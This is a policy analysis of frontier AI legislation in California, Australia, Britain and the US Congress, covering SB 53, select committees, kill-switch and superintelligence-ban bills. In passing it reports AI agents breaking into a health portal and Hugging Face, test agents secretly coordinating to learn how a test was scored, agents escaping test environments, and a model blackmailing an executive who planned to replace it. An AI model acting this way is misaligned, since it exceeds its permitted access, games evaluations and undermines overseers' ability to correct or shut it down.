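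The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wrote that California needed safety protocols and enforceable penalties. He wanted these to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

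Taken literally, the veto message implies that safety rules for frontier AI were politically acceptable in 2024 and that the governor objected to only one version of them. But a governor who wanted to please the companies opposing the bill could have written the same message, because praising a bill's aims would not commit him to anything. The governor's treatment of a milder bill is better evidence of what he would accept.

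### An expert group and a narrower bill

Newsom asked three people to lead the expert group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, so opponents of regulation could not easily dismiss the group as alarmists.

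Their report of 17 June 2025 advises policymakers to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of older technologies such as search engines. It recommends that developers disclose the dangers of their models and what they are doing about them, and cites the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as the precedent to avoid. Developers would have to report incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The report also supports outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, and it warns that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive people to get around oversight. It does not take up SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

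Wiener already had a second bill, SB 53, before the legislature. The original version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July, about three weeks after the report appeared, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered further amendments based on the report, including yearly outside audits. These would start only in 2030, to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow.

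The table compares the main provisions. The July column includes the amendments of 16 July, and the last column lists a second expert group's main proposals, which Newsom published in November 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Expert proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required before training | Disclose safety practices | Write, follow and publish | Same, for large developers | State sets minimum standards |
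| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, fewer incidents | Expanded |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Recommended | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks | No headline proposal |
| Outside audits | Required | Outside evaluation recommended | Yearly from 2030 | Dropped | Testing at every stage |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not recommended | Disclose whether it exists | Dropped | Required, and the state can order a shutdown |
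| Limits on recursive self-improvement | None | None | None | None | State power to impose a cap |

Wiener conceded a lot between July and September to reduce opposition. The bill lost the audits and its protection for contractors who report dangers. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the yearly revenue above which developers faced the full requirements rose from $100 million to $500 million. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Damage of over $1 billion still counted.

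Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. California law now lists loss of control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, describing it as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

The final law narrowed the duty to report incidents. The July version would have covered any loss of control that damaged property and any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law covers these incidents only if somebody is killed or injured. If an agent broke into another company's computers and copied its files without hurting anyone, in most cases the agent's developer would not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

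### What the June 2025 report achieved

The report's effect is easier to judge than that of the later inquiries because it came before the break-outs of 2026. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents entered the bill within weeks of the report, which suggests that it mattered. The committee's analysis also quotes the report in support of each duty. The analyses record votes in two Assembly committees, and nobody voted against the bill in either.

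But SB 53 was also far weaker than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it, but lets them decide which risks are tolerable. Newsom might have signed a bill that mild in 2024 without any expert group. Since SB 53 had both the experts' endorsement and weaker requirements, it is hard to say how much each influenced his decision to sign.

The audits help to separate the two explanations. The expert group had endorsed outside evaluation, and legislators relied on that endorsement when they wrote audits into the bill. The audits would have let outsiders check the companies' work, but Wiener dropped them within two months to placate opponents. The experts' endorsement was not enough to save the audits, though their report apparently helped with duties that companies could easily accept. Anthropic, which would have to carry out those duties, supported the bill.

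On this evidence, the bill came within the Overton window more because its content changed than because the window shifted. The expert report still achieved something by supplying a version of regulation that the governor could sign without seeming to contradict his recent veto.

### Newsom's second group of experts

In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped from test environments, Newsom issued an executive order that convened another group of experts. He published the group's recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News, a community newspaper near Los Angeles, ran an account that reads much like a press release and names four advisers. They include Gillian Hadfield, who studies how law can govern AI, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The other two had also held posts in or advised the federal government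 under Democratic presidents. Tama's research suggests that a panel with Republicans on it would have more influence in Washington, but this matters less in California, where Democrats dominate the legislature.

The proposals revive most of what SB 53 had lost and go further than SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving this to companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the attorney general would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous one. The new proposals would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

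California would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train more capable successors with little or no human input. The closest existing provision, in SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. A regulator can learn from the summary that a company is automating its research, but cannot use it to make the company slow down.

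The incidents of 2026 probably explain more of this change than the experts do. Newsom had asked the group to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models, so that idea was already in its instructions. Outside checks were also returning without the group's help, as Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The cap on self-improvement is more likely to have been the group's own idea, although Coxon's resignation post had made the subject famous that September.

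Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their models, but he has now published a plan that would let the state order shutdowns. That is good evidence that he thinks such a power is politically safe to propose. But he leaves office in January 2027 and will not have to sign or veto the bill that follows. His successor and legislators who want re-election will face the companies' opposition instead, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement at that stage in 2025.

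### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Parliament set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, but the public did not hear about the breach until September, so public anger over it cannot explain why the inquiry began. The breach later gave the committee a concrete case to investigate.

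Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology to the committee in early October. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that he also described new monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon added that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. Once the company responsible for the breach had backed compulsory reporting, hardly any politician could have found it risky to endorse.

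The committee sent its first advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October, well before its final report. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It said security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. It also called for an immediate review of how the government protects its own data, a review of copyright settings, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

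On 10 November the government announced that it would introduce compulsory "Australian AI Standards" for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce both duties. The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, came out later that month.

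### Had the government already decided?

The government promised legislation before the final report was published, so the report's 46 recommendations cannot have caused that promise, though they may still affect what the law contains. The October letter is more likely to have influenced the decision, since it arrived four weeks before the announcement and the government described its measures as aligned with the committee's early advice. But ministers have an interest in presenting their plans as what a cross-party committee wanted. The proposals that Xinhua reports from the letter also don't include the new regulator, so the government was probably not just copying the letter.

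AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), from Australia's national news agency, reports an accusation that the government vetted the letter before the committee sent it, and one senator's concern about interference. If ministers did help to shape the advice, its resemblance to their later policy is weak evidence that the committee persuaded them. The accusation may be false, and the government could have read a draft without changing it. Dated drafts would show whether any proposals were added or removed after ministers saw the letter.

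Australia had also considered compulsory rules before. The Albanese government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, then dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It changed its mind within the next eleven months. The most likely cause seems to be that a foreign company's agent broke into a system linked to the nation's health insurance, because this turned a general debate about guardrails into a question of protecting Australians' data. Without the committee, the government would probably still have promised to make companies report such incidents.

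The committee's main political contribution may have been to involve the opposition before there was a bill. Senator Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberal Party co-chaired it and publicly supported its advice on copyright. His party can still vote against the legislation, but it would struggle to call independent evaluation extreme after a committee he co-chaired had recommended it. Tama attributes this kind of political cover to panels with members from both sides, although this committee's members were serving politicians.

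The final report also gives details that the October letter lacked. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. The committee suggests that frontier companies, most of which train their models abroad, could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. It also goes well beyond what the government had announced by proposing to license large data centres and other AI infrastructure, under national standards on power, water and location. It leaves open who would need a licence and who would issue it.

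### The companies' influence on the committee

Some critics thought the hearings served the companies. The Point's *AI Select Committee*, published on 14 October, two days after the letter, on a website run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, asks in its headline whether the inquiry was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". Such hearings do give executives a platform, and Kwon could use his to present OpenAI as a company that had apologised and now welcomed regulation.

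Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee also heard from unions, researchers and ordinary Australians. The recommendations are a better guide to the companies' influence than the list of witnesses, which doesn't show whose evidence the members believed.

Two of the committee's recommendations suit the companies. Under the first, regulators could not base a penalty on what a company had been obliged to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, which may also encourage companies to report honestly. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The second, on copyright, did not expressly require companies to get permission before training models on Australian work. Senator Pocock argued in a dissenting report that they should have to, and wanted no changes to copyright law for three years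 while the authorities enforced the existing protections.

Other recommendations would cost AI companies a lot. They would have to pay for Australian content, with strong penalties for breaking the rules, and let outsiders monitor their work from inside the companies. Data centres would have to supply their own power. The companies' evidence may have softened particular rules, but a committee captured by the industry would be unlikely to recommend all of this.

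### Five weeks in the House of Commons

When Britain's inquiry into frontier AI began, one parliamentary report had already called for an AI law. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised a "patchy and confused" legal landscape. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to redress. But as *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) explains, it wanted a broader remedy, with a dedicated AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they went on sale and withdraw risky ones.

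In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament of 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced planning for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions, but he did not promise a bill on frontier AI. He also said that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, so that organisations would identify and report near misses.

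Byrne's committee held its first hearing the next day. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to answer them. Officials and the government's AI Security Institute appeared last. In the announcement that followed, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne complained that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

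The inquiry's first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 2026), appeared only five weeks later, on 18 November. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The report's central complaint is that the AI Security Institute can test models only because companies let it. The institute "is not a regulator", and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a new model before release or make a company act when the institute disagrees with the company's own safety assessment.

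The table lists the ten gaps the report identifies, each with the remedy described in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary for lawyers by the Society for Computers & Law.

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers decide, using the institute's technical evidence |
| No legal power to examine models | Independent evaluators get meaningful access |
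| No independent check of safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and use inside companies | Safeguards apply during development |
| No required safety evidence before release | Assessments that outsiders scrutinise, for high-risk systems |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Compulsory reports, including near misses |
| No power to stop an unsafe system | A regulator can pause, delay, prohibit or suspend |
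| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for these models |
| Unclear liability | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, with routes to redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting |

The committee wants the government to close these gaps with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator to enforce the rules, separate from the AI Security Institute, which would supply the evidence. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because Parliament can hold them to account. At present, each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its model meets it. The companies told MPs they would not release an unsafe model, but they described different thresholds.

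### The power to stop a model

The proposed regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service already in use if its risks could not be controlled. The human rights committee had already proposed withdrawing risky systems, so the most distinctive addition is the power to pause training. That power would cover incidents that happen inside a company before there is any product to withdraw.

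How much such a power would achieve depends on where companies do the work. The report acknowledges that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's jurisdiction develop most frontier models. A British regulator could keep a model out of the British market, but it could not stop an American company from training one in Texas, or recall an open-weight model once people around the world had downloaded its weights. The same power would achieve more in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

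Newsom published his experts' proposal for emergency shutdowns the same day HC 689 came out. The two groups had different members and answered to different governments, so neither is likely to have copied the other's finished report. More plausibly, both were responding to the incidents that both reports cite. This is a reason not to give either inquiry much credit for making the idea respectable. But the reports can now strengthen each other, because an MP or Californian legislator who wants a power to halt deployment can cite the report from the other jurisdiction.

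### Burnham's four principles

The government came closest to replying on 30 November, at the hearing where Burnham gave his "tipping point" warning. Questioned by MPs including Byrne, he set out four principles. People must control AI at every level and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good.

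Byrne told Burnham that these "echo a lot of the principles that we set out in our report". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), which reproduces the exchange, presents the report as the background to the prime minister's announcement. The announcement does resemble the report, particularly on incident reporting and independent checks. But the government was already moving in this direction. Narayan had raised near misses, independent scrutiny and the verification of companies' claims in his statement of 12 October, the day before the committee heard its first witness.

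Burnham himself said that his intervention had come from conversations with AI companies and other leaders and from the AI Security Institute, whose letter had reached him the day before. He also mentioned that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken the institute's letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham's account fits the dates better than Byrne's, but it does not rule out some influence from HC 689, since a prime minister has reasons to cite his own advisers instead of a committee of backbenchers.

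The report and the principles differ most in how binding they are. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the principles as guardrails for the international agreement that Burnham wants from the G20. Until then, he has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models. The committee considers such voluntary cooperation inadequate. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but announced neither a domestic regulator nor a bill. HC 689 had anticipated this course. It too calls for a convention on AI safety, and it asks ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, but it insists that diplomacy must not delay safeguards at home.

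HC 689 therefore added little to ministers' view of the danger, which they were getting from the institute and from the attacks themselves. Its contribution is a list of specific legal powers from a committee on which the governing party has a majority. Labour MPs who want a power to halt deployment can now cite their own colleagues instead of a campaign group. The inquiry will also stay open, and the committee has said it will track what happens to its recommendations. Parliamentary committees have seldom done this with the reports of public inquiries.

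Governments normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so a formal reply to HC 689 is not due until January 2027. In it, ministers will have to directly address the power to stop a model. Burnham's first principle requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not specify whether a regulator or the company would make that decision.

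## From attention to bills in the US Congress

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, but many bills never reach a vote, and the president can veto those that pass. By early December 2026, members had proposed independent audits, emergency shutdowns, compulsory testing and a ban on superintelligence, but none of these proposals had become federal law. By contrast, a British government with a majority can usually pass a bill once it decides to write one.

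### From the first hearings to the roadmap

Senators began questioning AI executives about the dangers of their products in the spring of 2023. At a hearing that May, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A senator could evidently mention extinction at that time, but Blumenthal quickly turned to a more familiar worry, suggesting that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind.

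Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group on AI, which published a roadmap in 2024. The Associated Press reported that the roadmap recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but that there was "little follow up". Even if Congress had approved the money, that would not have shown that compulsory rules were politically acceptable, because the spending would have required nothing of AI companies.

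In November 2023, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a separate bill, S. 3312, on AI research and accountability. It did not become law either. Thune later became majority leader, and he and Klobuchar were still revising the bill in September 2026. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper, a supporter of regulation, as saying, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

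### What members said in June 2025

Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many lawmakers thought of AI mainly as a dispute about data centres until Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. A stronger claim, that superintelligence and loss of control did not come up in Congress before 2026, can easily be checked against the transcripts Congress publishes.

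On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records that the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue AI army. He called the scenario "a wake-up call for Congress" and said that nobody should release such AI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

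One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in a race with China for commercial dominance and in a second race towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of what they built. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which the company's model tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it.

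Members of both parties raised the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* names seven who did so, out of the 16 members the transcript lists as present. It quotes the Democrat Jill Tokuda calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, and the Republican Dusty Johnson saying the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. The Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about automated AI research, and the Democrat Ro Khanna raised outside verification of safety standards.

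Another counterexample is a bill that Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced later in 2025. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on congress.wiki mentions "existential threats to humanity" and calls for the department to provide options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence.

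So the strong claim is false, but Sanger and Volz's weaker claim is fairly well supported. The seven members sat on a specialist committee that was discussing how to beat China that day. The head of CeSIA counted 40 members discussing such subjects by mid-2026, which was still under 8 per cent of Congress. Transformer's writer hoped that the new interest would last longer than that of spring 2023, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

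The hearing also introduced a bargain that Congress has still not settled, in which a federal law would set AI safety rules and preempt, or override, those of the states. Beall favoured such a law when asked about a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which members were then considering and the Senate rejected the following week. He said that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down but that the public wanted guardrails.

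### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, which differs somewhat from Axios' account.

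Congress had heard a witness predict loss of control, and the attack gave it an actual case with a named victim. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and three days later House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The attack may have drawn attention to the FRONTIER Act, but the idea for that bill predates it. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* points out that the bill was part of a larger draft its two main sponsors had already released.

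Anthropic's new Mythos models, like Hugging Face, were a worry that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Mother Jones that the prospects for a safety bill had improved as policymakers learned what the models could do in cybersecurity. He still thought Congress was some way from passing anything.

### Coxon, the chief executives and the calendar

Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September. The next day Khanna called for a federal agency to oversee AI, like those that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. Hawley told Altman that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

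Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports both these responses and a backlash. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz apparently doubted Coxon but took the danger seriously in the same week.

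On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Thune told reporters that he spoke to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward" for their bill. This is better evidence of influence than most of the September statements, because Thune led the Senate's Republicans and linked work on a specific bill to a specific event. But it was only a conversation, and the two senators were already working on the bill.

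Greg Casar, the Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, admitted in a speech on 15 September that he had at times "held back, for fear of sounding alarmist", according to Common Dreams. This is an example of what Kuran calls preference falsification. Casar had decided that stating his views plainly was now safe, or at least worth the risk, though the views themselves had not necessarily changed. He had announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have been what first persuaded him to speak.

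The dates suggest that Coxon and the chief executives supplied few new policies. Three of the four main proposals already had sponsors or a published draft, and Klobuchar's revised bill was based on one that was nearly three years old. In September, more legislators became willing to talk about the danger, and Republican leaders became more willing to engage with it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem gained attention after the proposals had been developed.

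Political support for AI legislation did not come together in time. The House had one week left before it went home to campaign, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut" in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. The same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a rather weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

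### Four proposals

The table compares the main proposals and places each on Treviño's scale, whose steps are unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. The placements are judgements about Congress as a whole in late 2026.

| Proposal | Main backers | Requirements for developers | Power to stop a model | Stage reached | Treviño's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in the House | Sensible |
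| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Safety assessments, independent audits, incident reports | Commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Referred to two House committees | Acceptable |
| Klobuchar proposal | Klobuchar (Democrat), in talks with Thune and Cruz (Republicans) | Test models with government experts | Not settled | Revised bill not introduced by late September | Acceptable |
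| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Build no superintelligence; pause advanced development | The ban and pause would apply by law | Introduced in both houses | Radical |

The kill switch has the widest support of the four. Lieu and Moran come from different parties, and the Republican senator John Kennedy prepared a similar measure for the Senate. President Trump has also said that he favours kill switches, although he said so before dismissing the September warnings. A kill switch is easy to explain and costs a company little unless it is used. Its weakness is technical. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Mother Jones that he knew of no public evidence that AI companies had ever practised an emergency shutdown. He also doubted that a switch would stop a model that had copied itself onto other people's servers.

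The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same figure. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that developers' duties would depend on their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess the companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its release, and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

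LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the original sponsors. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Critics have also argued with its details instead of ridiculing it, another sign that it is politically acceptable. One blog post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would escape the law.

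The bill falls short of "sensible" because its Republican support may not survive a stricter version. Trahan has been rewriting it to expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If she does, the bill could become stricter but lose the bipartisan backing that makes it look moderate.

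The political acceptability of Klobuchar's proposal is harder to judge because there is no bill for legislators to commit to. She has said that developers would have to work with government experts to verify and test their models, with a focus on nuclear and biological threats. Drafts would also have made companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause, according to unnamed sources in a Politico report cited by WLRN. Thune's involvement is the main reason to call the idea acceptable, since a Republican majority leader would be unlikely to negotiate publicly over something his party found extreme. But he had not agreed to a bill, and the talks stalled.

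Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. He reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

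The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It separately includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court could therefore find that the ban covered a product already on sale. Some legislators who want to prohibit a distant danger may refuse to vote for a ban that could reach current products.

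The ban is "radical" in Congress as a whole but already acceptable among progressive Democrats. Khanna co-sponsored it, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, has a plan that would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. A Republican sponsor would be the clearest sign of a wider shift. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn were due to speak at the same September event as Sanders and Casar, but speaking at an event commits a senator to much less than sponsoring a bill.

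### The president's objections

Trump has given several reasons for opposing binding rules. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, adding that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win at AI. Four days later he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, implying that AI leaders who did so had another motive.

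The argument about China is the most serious of these, because it holds even if AI is dangerous. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the danger remains and the United States loses its lead. Supporters of limits have two main replies. Casar argues that Chinese models depend partly on American technology, so American safeguards and export controls would slow China too. Sanders wants a treaty, and points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on nuclear weapons. Neither these replies nor Trump's argument establishes whether China would accept limits.

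Trump's opinion affects what other Republicans and his own officials will say. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz of "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Other former officials told them that some in the administration saw a need to do more but did not want to cross him. Republicans' silence is therefore weak evidence that they share his view of extinction.

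The administration has favoured voluntary measures. In early summer Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit new models, except open-source ones, for a 30-day safety review. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump called this self-policing. The accord is not legally binding, and as of 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

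According to the same article, the government's own testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Klobuchar's plan to have government experts test models would need a much stronger body.

Since September, Trump has nevertheless created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Commissioning the report suggests that he doesn't regard the whole subject as a hoax, though he may want a report that agrees with him. Sacks, who dismissed Coxon's warning as a coordinated media operation, serves on Trump's technology advisory council, apparently the same body.

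If the advisers did confirm a serious risk, their report could matter more than another warning from scientists, because Republicans would find it difficult to dismiss findings from a panel their own president chose. Tama's research partly supports this, since commissions created by the executive branch had more influence than those created by Congress. But he studied temporary panels, and this is a standing council.

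### What the midterms decided

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, in what *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) called a sweeping victory. *Democrats capture both chambers of Congress* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reported early on that the party had gained seven Senate seats, including one in Texas. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

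In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lau and colleagues interpret this as something like a mandate on AI policy. But the question combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction could give the same answer. The question also didn't cover which policy voters wanted. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development slowed, guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans.

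The local ballot measures are clearer because people voted on specific proposals, but they were about data centres. Most of the measures to restrict data centres passed. Landes reports that about 33 of some 45 did, while Crowell & Moring count more than 40 successes. According to Landes, voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A town that refuses planning permission has made a decision about land and electricity, and the company can still train the same model elsewhere.

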